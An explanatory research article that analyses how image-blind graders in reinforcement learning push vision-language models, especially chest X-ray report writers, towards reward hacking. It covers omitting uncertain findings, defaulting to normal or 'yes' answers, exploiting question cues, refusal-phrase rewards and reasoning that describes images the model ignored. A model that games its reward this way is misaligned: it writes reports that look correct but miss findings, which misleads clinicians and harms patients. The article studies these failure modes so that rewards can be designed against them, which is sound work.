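# What vision-language models learn when the reward cannot see the image

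## What does it mean for a grader not to see the image?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. People use these models to caption photographs, read charts, answer questions about scans and draft medical reports. Many developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt, a grader gives each answer a numerical score, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The model being trained is called the policy. The grader can be a formatting rule, an answer key, a metric or another model.

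Very often the grader is image-blind, meaning that it works from text alone. The policy receives an X-ray, but the grader receives only the policy's report, perhaps alongside a radiologist's. Training with such a grader may still teach the policy to use the X-ray, or it may teach the policy to write text that scores well, and researchers have to find out which by experiment. Radiology suits these experiments because hospital archives pair very large numbers of X-rays with written reports, and the usual automatic metrics compare one text with another.

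### One round of training

Most vision-language models have a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that joins them (Vo, 2026, *From Pixels to Prompts*). A common type of encoder cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each square into a list of numbers called a visual token. In Qwen3-VL, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, a small network then merges the visual tokens from each two-by-two block of squares into one, which the language model processes alongside the question (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The language model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on the image, the question and the answer so far.

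A vision-language model's output can depend only weakly on the image, because the architecture does not force the model to use the visual tokens. The language model has learned from text which words tend to follow which, so after "The heart size is" it may give "normal" a high probability with or without an X-ray.

Suppose the input is a frontal chest X-ray with a small left pleural effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), and the question offers the choices (A) left pleural effusion, (B) collapsed lung, (C) rib fracture and (D) no abnormality. *MedVLM-R1* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a scoring scheme that fits this case. The policy, a model with 2 billion parameters, samples six answers. An answer earns one point if its reasoning and final choice are inside the prescribed tags, with nothing outside them. It earns another point if the choice matches the answer key, or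 half a point if the right choice comes with extra words. Suppose two answers choose A and three choose a wrong letter, all in the correct format, and the sixth doesn't follow the format. The rewards are then 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 0.

Pan and colleagues then apply Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, here 1.17, from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, here 0.69. The resulting values, called advantages, are +1.21 for each of the two correct answers, −0.24 for each of the three wrong ones and −1.70 for the malformed one. The update makes answers with positive advantages more probable and answers with negative ones less so, and a clipping rule limits how far one update can go. Older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward,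 but GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this saving is why GRPO often runs with many samples per prompt. If all six answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no learning signal in that round.

The update also includes a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving its output probabilities away from those of an earlier copy, usually the starting model. This helps prevent forgetting and over-optimizing the reward, but it does not check the output against the image. If the starting model often used stock phrases, the penalty discourages the policy from dropping them.

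In this round, only the policy receives the X-ray. *HopChain* (2026) gives the general form, known as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Training maximises the average of a reward R(o, a), whose inputs are the output o and the correct answer a, but not the image. R is 1 if o and a are equivalent and 0 otherwise.

GRPO also gives every token in an answer the same advantage when the reward comes only at the end. A line of reasoning about "blunting of the left costophrenic angle" receives an advantage of +1.21 if the letter A follows it, whether the policy detected the blunting on the film or produced the phrase because it often accompanies effusions in text. Pan and colleagues show a mild case. When asked about a spine MRI, their trained model ruled out stomach ulcer and liver cirrhosis because the scan showed a spine. It then correctly picked "cord pathology" over "nerve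 compression" without describing anything wrong with the cord.

### Where reference reports come from

For a multiple-choice question, a human contributes only one letter to the reward. A human-written radiology report provides much more text, but that text is less closely tied to the image.

In routine care, a radiologist views the images with a short note on the patient's condition, the reason for the examination and any earlier imaging, then dictates the report using voice recognition. *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) collected 227,835 such studies from a Boston hospital, and much of the research on automatic report writing uses them. A typical report is 50 to 200 words long. The example in *Automated chest X-ray disease screening* has sections for history, technique and comparison with earlier examinations, and most reports then describe findings and end with an impression,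 which is the radiologist's summary. A finding is one observation, such as a pleural effusion, with its location and severity. Researchers use the radiologist's report as the reference when they compare it with a model's draft.

A reference can contain things the film does not show. Truhn, Geiger and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive bedside chest radiography dataset*, describe 215,381 intensive-care films from Aachen whose readers also had laboratory values, cross-sectional scans and functional test results. Only one radiologist read each film, so there was no second independent reading to catch mistakes. Radiologists do make mistakes, and *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* gives day-to-day discrepancy rates of 3 to 5% for radiology reporting in general practice. In an evaluation described in the review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, clinicians found clinically significant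 errors in chest X-ray reports written by humans as well as in those written by a model, Flamingo-CXR.

Researchers can remove some of the mismatch by editing the reports. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, gave their model a single frontal X-ray and tested it on reports without mentions of earlier studies, which the model could not have known about. This kind of editing cannot restore a finding that the radiologist left out.

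### Four graders and one X-ray

Suppose the film with the effusion also shows an enlarged heart, a catheter and a faint nodule in the right lung. The radiologist's report mentions the effusion, the heart and the catheter but not the nodule. The policy has to write its own report, and a developer has to choose a grader.

**Text rules** use only the policy's output. The formatting point in Pan and colleagues' scheme is one example, and other rules count keywords or check length. A formatting rule gives full marks to a draft with the right headings, even if the film belongs to another patient. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built an extreme version as a stress test. It gives +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for any other response, so the best policy writes that phrase for every image.

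**Reference comparisons** set the output beside an answer key or a reference report. The image enters only through what a person wrote about it. Ostmeier, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *GREEN*, trained a language model to compare two reports, count the findings that match and sort the errors into six types: a false finding, a missed finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier examination that the reference lacks, and the omission of a comparison that the reference contains. The score is

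GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + clinically significant errors),

or zero if nothing matches. It follows radiologists' error counts more closely than older metrics do, but it has no access to the film. A draft that names the effusion, the heart and the catheter scores 3/3, or 1. A draft that also names the nodule is the better report. If the comparing model counts the nodule as a clinically significant false finding, that draft scores 3/(3 + 1), or 0.75. Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026), in *RadRef*, point out the companion problem: when the draft and the reference both omit a finding, a comparison of texts has no evidence that anyone missed it.

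Gundersen and colleagues rewarded generated reports by comparing them with reference reports. Their metric, RadCliQ, combines a measure of similar wording, a measure of agreement on common diagnoses, and RadGraph-F1, the overlap between the clinical entities and relations in the two reports. They also trained the model to draw boxes around anatomical structures and findings, and rewarded overlap with the boxes in the dataset. The grader for this task is image-blind too, since it compares one set of coordinates with another. A task can therefore be very hard to do without the image even when its grader is image-blind. How much a policy gains from using the image depends on how well it can do with text alone.

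**Judges with the image** are models that receive the picture, the prompt and the response, and return a score. *VL-GenRM* (2025) sets out the usual training. Each example pairs a preferred response y⁺ with a rejected response y⁻ to the same image I and prompt x, and the training minimises

−log σ(r(I, x, y⁺) − r(I, x, y⁻)),

where r is the judge's score and σ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1. Another version asks a vision-language model whether the response is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. In both, I is an input, but nothing in the formula obliges r to vary with it. If the preferred responses also tend to be longer or more fluent, a judge can reach a low loss from the text alone. It might then prefer the draft with the nodule because that draft gives more detail, and its score would look just like the score of a judge that had detected the nodule.

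**Claim checkers** test the statements in the output against the image one at a time. RadRef, the metric of Schwartz and colleagues, covers 69 chest findings. For each one, a vision-language model answers whether the finding is present and, as a separate question, whether the chest is free of it. RadRef combines these answers with several free-form descriptions of the film by another model to produce a belief, between 0 and 1, that the finding is present. A language model then sorts the findings by whether the draft asserts them, denies them or doesn't mention them. Before weighting for clinical relevance and confidence, the score is the belief minus ¾ for an asserted finding, ¼ minus the belief for a denied one, and 0 for one not mentioned. If the belief in the nodule is 0.9, a draft scores 0.15 for asserting it and −0.65 for denying it. The calculation uses no reference, but the belief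 is a model's estimate and can be wrong. If it is 0.2 when the nodule is there, a correct draft scores −0.55 for asserting it.

Whether a grader counts as image-blind depends on the inputs to its score, not its name. One of Yao and colleagues' rewards gives credit for visual evidence, but it is image-blind in their safety experiments because it verifies that evidence by matching keywords.

### Why training favours blind graders

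Training needs a very large number of scores. Gundersen and colleagues ran 300 steps with 512 prompts each and sampled eight outputs per prompt, which comes to about 1.2 million outputs in a run. Even their text-only report metric was slow enough that they ran 32 copies of it in parallel. Matching a letter against an answer key takes almost no compute, but checking claims against films takes much more. Two questions on each of 69 findings make 138 per film, or about 21 million for a run of that size if every film is new and the eight drafts for each film share one set of answers. The model that answers them in RadRef's main version has 27 billion parameters. According to Yao and colleagues, automated rewards tend to score what is easy to verify, such as a keyword, a format or a matching answer, because they have to run at scale with little compute.

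Developers probably have reasons besides cost for using a grader that doesn't see the image. Archives already hold hundreds of thousands of radiologists' reports that can serve as references. Checking claims against the image requires a vision model reliable enough to overrule the policy, and a developer who is training a specialist because general models read X-rays poorly may not have one. But a grader that doesn't see the image leaves more room for reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing the intended task better.

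### Correct, dependent on the image, learned from images

When a model's score on a visual benchmark rises after training, it is tempting to conclude that the model has learned to see better. That conclusion bundles three claims. The output is correct if it is true of the image. It depends on the image if it changes when someone removes, blanks or swaps the picture. The skill was learned from images if the pictures in the training run contributed to it. (Visual grounding, a common term in this literature, covers correctness and dependence together: the image determines what the model says, and what the model says is true of the image.) Each claim can hold while the other two fail:

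- Correct only: a policy that writes "no collapsed lung" for every film is right about most of them.
- Dependent only: a policy whose training run contained no pictures confuses left and right, so its answer changes with the film and is wrong each time.
- Learned from images only: a policy that learned from real films to judge heart size sees "known heart failure" in the notes, answers "enlarged" without using the film, and is wrong.

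Models often answer correctly without the image. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), the medical model MedGemma-4B almost always chose "no pathology seen" when the image was removed, so its accuracy was very high on normal scans and very low on abnormal ones. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model scored 55.3% on the full set of questions. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a text-only model of 3 billion parameters, trained without the images on the public questions of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On the held-out test, it beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison, including some with hundreds of billions of parameters. A high score on that test is therefore poor evidence that a model has examined any X-rays.

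A model can depend on images without having learned from them. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on geometry problems with GRPO, once with the real diagrams and once with a grey canvas in place of each one, which is a form of blind training. Tested with real diagrams, the model trained on them gained 23.8 percentage points over a starting accuracy of 17.5%. The model trained on grey canvases gained 12.5 points, about 52% of that gain. Without any image at test, both gains shrank to less than 4 points. The grey-canvas model therefore needed diagrams to show its improvement, although it had seen none during the run. Tidier formatting does not explain this, since the share was almost the same (51%) on questions where the starting model had already given a readable answer. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the share rose to 78%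 (95% confidence interval 64 to 92%). Most likely, the starting models could already extract something from a diagram, and practice on text alone improved what they did with it. The experiment covers only geometry and one family of models, so the percentages may not carry over to X-rays.

Each claim needs its own test. An answer key or an expert can determine whether a single output is correct. Testing whether the output depends on the image requires at least a second output, produced with a different image or none. The chest radiography study, for example, measures how often an answer flips when a film with the opposite label replaces the original, a rate that is necessarily zero for a text-only model. Testing whether the model learned from images requires a second training run without them. None of the four graders makes either comparison when it scores one answer to one X-ray, so even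 an error-free claim checker would give a lucky guess about the nodule the same reward as a careful reading of the image.

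## What does an image-blind reward push a policy towards?

A grader that never receives the image can still change how a policy describes images. For a simple kind of reward, a short calculation gives the direction of the change. Given a question q and an image v, the starting model produces output y with probability π₀(y | q, v), and the policy in training produces it with probability π(y | q, v). The image-blind reward r(q, y) depends only on the question and the output.

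### The best policy under a blind reward

For one question and one image, training with a KL penalty of weight b tries to maximise

(average of r(q, y) under π) − b · KL(π ‖ π₀).

KL(π ‖ π₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average under π of log(π/π₀). It is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and positive otherwise. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best policy is

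π\*(y | q, v) = π₀(y | q, v) · exp(r(q, y)/b) / Z(q, v),

where Z(q, v) is the sum of the numerator over all outputs, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a proof that needs only algebra. Writing out π\* shows that the objective equals b · log Z(q, v) − b · KL(π ‖ π\*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never above zero and reaches zero only when π is π\*. Physicists know the formula for π\* as the Boltzmann distribution, and control theorists derived it again in the 2000s. *Learning When to Think* (2026) derives it for a vision-language model using Lagrange multipliers.

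Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and exp(r/b) as the evidence. When the reward is blind, that "evidence" contains nothing about the film, so all of the optimum's dependence on the image comes from the starting model. The effect of the reward is easiest to see in the odds between two outputs, a comparison that *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) also uses:

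π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) · exp((r(q, y₁) − r(q, y₂))/b).

Z has cancelled, and the last factor doesn't contain v. A blind reward therefore multiplies the odds by the same number for every image.

### One push, two films

Suppose chest film A shows a pleural effusion and chest film B does not. When asked about effusions, the starting model reports one with probability 0.8 on A and 0.1 on B. The reward is 1 point higher for "no effusion" than for reporting one, whichever film is shown. These numbers are illustrative.

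On film A, the starting odds of reporting an effusion are 0.8/0.2, or 4. At b = 0.5, the reward divides these odds by exp(2), about 7.4, which leaves odds of 0.54 and a probability of 0.35. The same division on film B lowers the probability from 0.1 to about 0.015, and halving b would square the divisor for both films.

| | Starting model | b = 0.5 | b = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reporting an effusion on A | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
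| Probability of reporting an effusion on B | 0.10 | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Gap between the films | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| Odds ratio between the films | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Information from the image (bits) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| Accuracy if 10% of films are like A | 89.0% | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 85.0% | 66.8% | 53.3% |

The odds ratio stays at 36, so the policy's probabilities still distinguish the films. At b = 0.25, someone with access to those probabilities could separate the films by flagging any film where the probability of "effusion" is above 0.01. But a doctor reads the text, which is now almost always "no effusion". If the policy always writes its most probable answer, it already gives A and B the same answer at b = 0.5.

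The row on information uses a definition from *Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026), which is the average KL divergence between the policy's probabilities with the image and without one. Here the probabilities without an image are the average over A and B, assuming the two are equally common. The image contributes 0.40 bits to the starting model's answer and 0.03 bits to the trained policy's answer at b = 0.25.

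Ordinary accuracy does not reveal the damage. If one film in ten has an effusion, accuracy rises after training because the false reports the policy stops making on clear films outnumber the additional effusions it misses. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on films with the finding and on films without it, falls towards 50%, the score for always giving the same answer.

The values of b in the table are also mild. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) reports that a widely used training library had a default of 0.04 in early 2025. At that weight, a reward gap of 1 divides the odds by exp(25), or about 72 billion. Korbak and colleagues point out that if the penalty is removed altogether, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. Under a blind reward, that output is the same for every film paired with the same question. Yao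 and colleagues found something close to this in practice, where a reward favouring refusals pushed models towards refusing whatever the image showed.

So the KL penalty preserves the ratios between films but not the difference a reader would notice. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with this penalty, the optimum also never gives zero probability to an output that the starting model could produce. That guarantee is weak in practice because GRPO learns only from outputs it samples. An answer with probability 0.002 appears in about 1.6% of groups of eight, so a later, better reward would rarely have an example of it to reinforce.

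### When a blind reward does no harm

If two outputs receive the same reward, the exponential factor is 1 and their relative odds are the same as in the starting model. A reward that scores "effusion" and "no effusion" equally on every film therefore doesn't change the odds between them. The point that Pan and colleagues award for correct tags appears to be a reward of this kind.

A style reward is safe when the starting model is as likely to use the rewarded style when it makes the true claim as when it makes the false one. Suppose that on film A the model always puts "no effusion" inside the tags but does so for only half of its "effusion" answers, perhaps because those are longer. A 1-point reward for tags at b = 0.25 then lowers the probability of "effusion" from 0.80 to 0.67, even though the reward is only for the tags. A length reward does not meet this condition for reports, because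 a shorter report usually names fewer findings.

Even a small preference between claims can have a large effect if b is small. The effect depends on the reward gap divided by b, so at b = 0.001 a gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A model used as a grader might well prefer reassuring wording by that much, and a developer checking its scores by eye would have trouble noticing.

### What GRPO does differently

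The derivation assumes that training reaches the optimum of the stated objective. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that GRPO and its relatives optimise substitutes that only approximate this objective. The approximation matters when the reward is blind to the image.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation introduces one difference between images. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out its effect when the reward is either 0 or 1. If the policy earns the reward with probability p, a rewarded answer has the advantage √((1 − p)/p) and an unrewarded one −√(p/(1 − p)). The gap between them is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest when p is 0.5 and grows as p approaches 0 or 1. In the example, "no effusion" has probability 0.2 on film A and 0.9 on film B, so the gap is 2.5 on A and 3.3 on B. The push therefore differs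 slightly between images, but it depends only on how often the policy already gives the rewarded answer, not on whether that answer is true.

The division also removes the effect of the size of the reward gap. If "no effusion" scores higher by 0.01 and nothing else in the reward varies, the advantages are the same as for a gap of 1. Under the exact formula with b = 0.5, a gap of 0.01 would change the odds by only 2%.

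Vojnovic and Yun found a further difference in the penalty. The gradient GRPO computes for it is not the gradient of the KL divergence above. For a question with two possible answers and large groups, they solve for the point where training settles. For the effusion example at b = 0.5, their solution gives probabilities of about 0.13 on A and 0.002 on B. The odds ratio rises from 36 to about 62, while the gap shrinks to 0.13, compared with 0.34 under the exact formula. They also prove that the rewarded answer ends with a probability of at least 1/(1 + b²), provided the starting model gave it any probability. At b = 0.04 this minimum is 99.8%, even on a film where the starting model was almost certain of an effusion.

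Some versions of the algorithm are closer to the textbook objective. Vojnovic and Yun show that dropping the division and correcting the penalty restores the standard form, and *EditGRPO* (Zhang, Malon and colleagues, 2025) drops the division in its default method. None of these variants gives the reward any information about the film.

A real network also can't produce every possible set of probabilities, so it may be unable to reach π\*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a small b then drives training towards policies that concentrate on a few high-scoring outputs, even when π\* would keep the starting model's variety. Stopping training early instead leaves the policy closer to the starting model. π\* therefore seems a better guide to the direction in which training pushes the policy than to where a given run will end.

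The assumption that fails most clearly is that each pair of question and image can be optimised separately. All pairs share one network, so training on one changes the answers to others. For example, Ye and colleagues' grey-canvas model improved on real diagrams, although a pair-by-pair formula predicts no change on images outside the training run. Such generalisation could also do harm if, say, a policy that has learned to deny effusions starts to deny collapsed lungs.

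### Rewards that compare a report with a reference

A reference report is different because a person wrote it about the film in question. Call the score s(y, ref). Many films look alike to the policy, and their references differ, so the policy does best by maximising its average score over the references that such a film might have. In the formula, r(q, y) gives way to

R(q, v, y) = average of s(y, ref) over the references for films like v.

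The reward now depends on v again, so a policy can earn more reward by examining the film. But it has to predict what a radiologist would have written.

Suppose GREEN, the metric of Ostmeier and colleagues, scores a draft whose five statements about normal anatomy all match the reference. The policy has also detected signs of a faint nodule, and references for films like this one mention a nodule with probability 0.3. The comparing model counts a missed nodule or a falsely reported one as one clinically significant error. The numbers are again illustrative.

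- If the draft leaves the nodule out, it scores 5/5 when the reference doesn't mention one and 5/6 when it does. The average is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.833 = 0.95.
- If the draft states the nodule, it scores 6/6 when the reference agrees and 5/6 when it doesn't. The average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.833 = 0.88.

Leaving the nodule out increases the reward by about 0.07, so training makes the policy less likely to mention it. Under the exact formula with b = 0.04, the odds of mentioning the nodule fall by a factor of about 5, so a policy that mentioned it half the time before training would mention it 16% of the time afterwards.

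The break-even point depends on the rest of the report. Let s be the score of the draft without the uncertain finding and p the probability that the reference mentions the finding. From the formula for GREEN, stating it pays only if

p > s/(1 + s).

If the rest of the report is perfect, p has to exceed 0.5 for the policy to gain by stating the nodule. If the rest scores 0.38, about the average GREEN score of Zhang and colleagues' best model on MIMIC-CXR, 0.28 is enough. When p is between these values, a mediocre policy can gain by stating a nodule that a better policy would gain by leaving out. As training improves the easy parts of a report, the probability needed to justify including an uncertain finding rises.

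F1, a more common score for matching findings, behaves similarly. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) shows that the best probability threshold depends on the highest F1 achievable and never exceeds 0.5. But it also shows that if a classifier cannot tell one case from another, predicting a label for every case maximises expected F1 on that label over a whole test set. So uncertainty doesn't always lead to omission, and developers would have to work out whether their own metric favours omitting or over-reporting findings, taking into account whether they compute it per report or over the whole dataset.

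Even within GREEN, the incentives differ for minor and serious findings. A false statement doesn't lower the score if the comparing model judges it clinically insignificant, and a guess that happens to match the reference report raises any score below 1. The reward therefore favours leaving out the nodule but guessing at trivial findings. This would fit Gundersen and colleagues' warning that policies can exploit GREEN through the length of their reports.

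GREEN's weakness for patients is that it weights missed and false findings equally. If missing a nodule does four times as much harm as reporting one that isn't there, a report should mention a nodule whenever its probability exceeds 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. When the rest of the report is perfect, a policy trained on GREEN mentions a finding only if its probability exceeds 0.5, so it omits every finding between 0.2 and 0.5.

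A policy would score higher by learning to detect the nodule than by never mentioning it. A policy that always states the nodule averages 0.88, one that never does averages 0.95, and one that can tell which films have a nodule in the reference scores 1. But the policy can go from 0.88 to 0.95 at once by changing its wording, while gaining the remaining 0.05 requires a new visual skill. Once the policy has almost stopped mentioning nodules, few of its samples contain the statement it needs to gain that 0.05.

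In the extreme case, a policy extracts nothing from the film. Its best estimate for each abnormality is then how often references mention it across the whole dataset. Most abnormalities are rare enough to fall below the threshold, so the policy writes a normal report. Zhang and colleagues give the same explanation for the generic "no abnormality" reports they saw when they trained with GRPO alone. *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) describes a related task, checking chest X-ray reports, in which records listed 2.2 findings on average before training and exactly one afterwards. When the reward included a penalty for omissions, every record listed all 12 findings on the checklist.

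So far we have assumed that the reference describes the film accurately. But the 0.3 in the example is the probability that the reference mentions a nodule, which can be lower than the probability that there is one. Suppose there is a nodule and the policy detects it with certainty, but radiologists mention nodules of this kind only 30% of the time, because they overlook them or think them unimportant. The calculation is the same, so the policy still gets a higher reward by leaving the nodule out. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the general problem of rewards that sometimes mark wrong answers as correct. If the errors are frequent enough to favour wrong answers overall, training without a KL penalty drives the policy to give only wrong answers. Any KL penalty prevents this, but if b is small, the policy can still end up giving almost only wrong answers.

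### When the question gives the answer away

When answers are graded against a key, the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so an answer's average reward is the probability that it matches the key. Suppose the question is "Is there a pleural effusion?" and the key is "yes" for 90% of the X-rays in the training set. A policy that always answers "yes" gets an average reward of 0.9, and reading every X-ray perfectly would add only 0.1.

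The imbalance affects even a policy that uses the film. From the question alone, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of "yes". If the film looks clear, and that appearance is four times as likely without an effusion as with one, the odds fall to 9 to 4. "Yes" is still right 69% of the time, so the policy gets more reward by answering "yes" despite the clear appearance. In a set with equal numbers of each answer, "no" would be the better choice for the same film. The policy's habit is correct for its training set but becomes an error at a hospital where effusions are less common.

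GRPO can make the habit of answering "yes" hard to unlearn. If the policy answers "yes" in every sample, all the answers in a group earn the same reward, so the remaining 0.1 provides no learning signal. Only the KL penalty still changes the policy, by pulling it back towards the starting model.

Published test sets contain such giveaways, and training on a set built the same way would reward a policy for using them. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, a medical model given only the questions scored 91.8% on a block where every finding was present, so always answering "yes" would have scored 100%. On a block with 650 "yes" and 750 "no" answers, it scored 46.4%, below the 53.6% it would have scored by always answering "no". Its balanced accuracy over both blocks was 49.4%, about chance.

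Balancing "yes" and "no" answers removes only the most obvious clue to the answer. The text-only model in *MIRAGE* beat radiologists on ReXVQA by more than 10% on average, which the paper attributes to hidden cues in the questions and in the structure of the benchmark. Using tasks that cannot be answered from the text would remove the reward for exploiting such cues.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining always has a lower expected score than the best guess, even when that guess is unlikely to be right. With four equally likely options, a guess scores 0.25 on average and "I can't tell from this film" scores 0. A policy that is unsure about a nodule therefore does best to leave it out of a report scored by GREEN and to commit to an answer on a multiple-choice question. The doctor doesn't find out in either case that the policy was unsure.

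## Do models graded only on final answers come to rely on the image less?

In *MedVLThinker*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained open vision-language models on two sets of medical multiple-choice questions. Surprisingly, the set without images raised scores on image benchmarks more than the set with images did. The text-only set had 16,512 medical exam questions, while the image set had 115,456 questions about figures in biomedical papers, from the PMC-VQA dataset. Both runs used GRPO, and an output earned +1 if its format and final choice were correct and −1 otherwise.

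The 7-billion-parameter starting model averaged 53.5% on six benchmarks of questions about medical images. Its average rose to 54.9% with text-only training and to 53.7% with image training. The 3-billion-parameter model started at 49.1% and rose to 53.2% with text-only training and to 52.3% with image training.

At 7 billion parameters, the text-trained model's lead comes from a single benchmark, PathVQA, which asks about pathology slides. It scored 66.8% there, against 57.1% for the image-trained model. Over the other five benchmarks, the image-trained model was slightly ahead, at 53.0% against 52.5%. Still, training with images brought surprisingly little advantage on questions about images.

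Huang and colleagues blame the data, since GPT-3.5 wrote the PMC-VQA questions and many may be poor. Alternatively, practice on text may improve how a model uses information it can already extract from an image, as in the geometry experiment of Ye and colleagues. *X-Reasoner* (2025) also reports that text-only medical training raised scores on multimodal medical benchmarks. A third possibility is that the wording of the benchmark questions gives away many of the answers, which would let a model improve without using the images. Removing the images should help to separate these explanations.

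### Three measures of dependence

Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this with the 7-billion-parameter models that Huang and colleagues had released: the starting model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B), the text-trained one and the image-trained one. They drew 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: PathVQA, PMC-VQA, and two radiology sets called SLAKE and VQA-RAD. Each model answered every question three times, once with the right image, once with a plain grey square and once with a "shuffled" image, which the paper describes as a random image from the same benchmark. They then computed three measures:

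- The Visual Reliance Score (VRS) is accuracy with the right image minus accuracy with the shuffled one.
- Image Sensitivity (IS) is the share of questions on which the answer changes when the image is shuffled, whether or not either answer is correct.
- The Hallucinated Visual Reasoning Rate (HVRR) is the share of questions on which the model's reasoning describes something in the image but its answer stays the same after shuffling. A program detects such descriptions by looking for words such as "shows", "left" or "irregular" in statements that add something to the question.

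Here is an invented example with five questions about chest X-rays.

| Finding asked about | Correct answer | Answer with the right film | Answer with another film | Reasoning describes the film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Collapsed lung | no | no | no | yes |
| Enlarged heart | yes | no | yes | no |
| Rib fracture | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Catheter | no | no | no | yes |

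The model answers four of the five questions correctly with the right films and three with the other films, scored against the same answer key, so VRS is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Three answers change, so IS is 60%. On two questions the model describes the film and doesn't change its answer, so HVRR is 40%.

The second row shows a weakness of IS and HVRR. If neither film shows a collapsed lung, correctly answering "no" to both lowers IS and raises HVRR. If a share p of the films have the finding in question, a perfect reader's answer changes from one film to the other with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 50% and is 18% when p is 0.1. Zafar and colleagues take an IS below 50% as a sign that answers don't vary with the image, but on yes/no questions a perfect reader could score below that too. Comparing two models on the same questions is safer than interpreting either model's score alone.

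### What changed after training

| | Starting model | Text-trained | Image-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, right image | 56.5% | 56.2% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy, grey square | 43.5% | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| Accuracy, shuffled image | 43.8% | 45.8% | 48.8% |
| VRS | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.100 |
| IS | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |
| Reasoning describes the image | 68% | 74% | 70% |
| HVRR | 38% | 40% | 43% |

After image training, the model answered 235 of the 400 questions correctly, up from 226, but it changed its answer on 159, down from 193. Zafar and colleagues conclude that this kind of training improves a model's accuracy but makes its answers depend less on the image. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a plain-language account of the work, calls this a "fundamental trade-off".

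The best evidence for their view comes from PMC-VQA, the benchmark built from the same dataset as the training questions. Image training raised accuracy from 50% to 57% with the right figure, from 29% to 48% with a grey square and from 25% to 44% with a shuffled figure. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. The model gained 19 points when it had no usable figure and only 7 when it had the right one, most likely because it had learned how the right answers in PMC-VQA are worded.

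Training on video can have a similar effect. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) tested a model with 8 billion parameters on 105 questions about short clips. Training raised its accuracy from 37.1% to 41.9% with the frames in order, and from 17.1% to 27.6% with no frames.

The HVRR figures add little to IS. When the image-trained model described the image in its reasoning, its answer stayed the same after shuffling 60.9% of the time, compared with 60.2% over all questions. For the other two models, the figures also differ by only about 3 points. A description of the image in the reasoning is therefore almost no evidence of whether the answer depended on the image. Similarly, *MIRAGE* reports that its text-only model wrote explanations of chest X-rays that were sometimes indistinguishable from those of leading multimodal models.

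### Opposite movements on VQA-RAD

On VQA-RAD, image training raised one of the two main measures, VRS, from 0.09 to 0.17, which suggests more dependence on the image. It lowered the other, IS, from 43% to 29%, which suggests less.

Zafar and colleagues suggest that VRS rose because the model had learned more reliable text shortcuts. But a shortcut that uses only the question gives the same answer whichever image is shown, so it adds the same amount to both accuracies and doesn't change the difference between them.

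Counting the changes in each direction gives a better explanation. VRS is the share of answers that shuffling turns from right to wrong, minus the share it turns from wrong to right. IS is the share of answers that change at all, including from one wrong answer to another. If all 100 VQA-RAD questions had only two possible answers, no wrong answer could change to another wrong one, and we could calculate the number of changes in each direction from VRS and IS. For the starting model, shuffling would turn 26 right answers wrong and 17 wrong answers right. For the image-trained model, it would turn 23 right answers wrong and 6 wrong answers right.

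On this reading, the image-trained model made three fewer of the changes expected from a model that reads images well, and eleven fewer of the changes that happen when the right image misleads the model. That looks more like using images better than like ignoring them. The text-trained model, which was also 63% accurate, would have made 28 changes of the first kind and 14 of the second.

### Does lower sensitivity mean that the model ignores the image?

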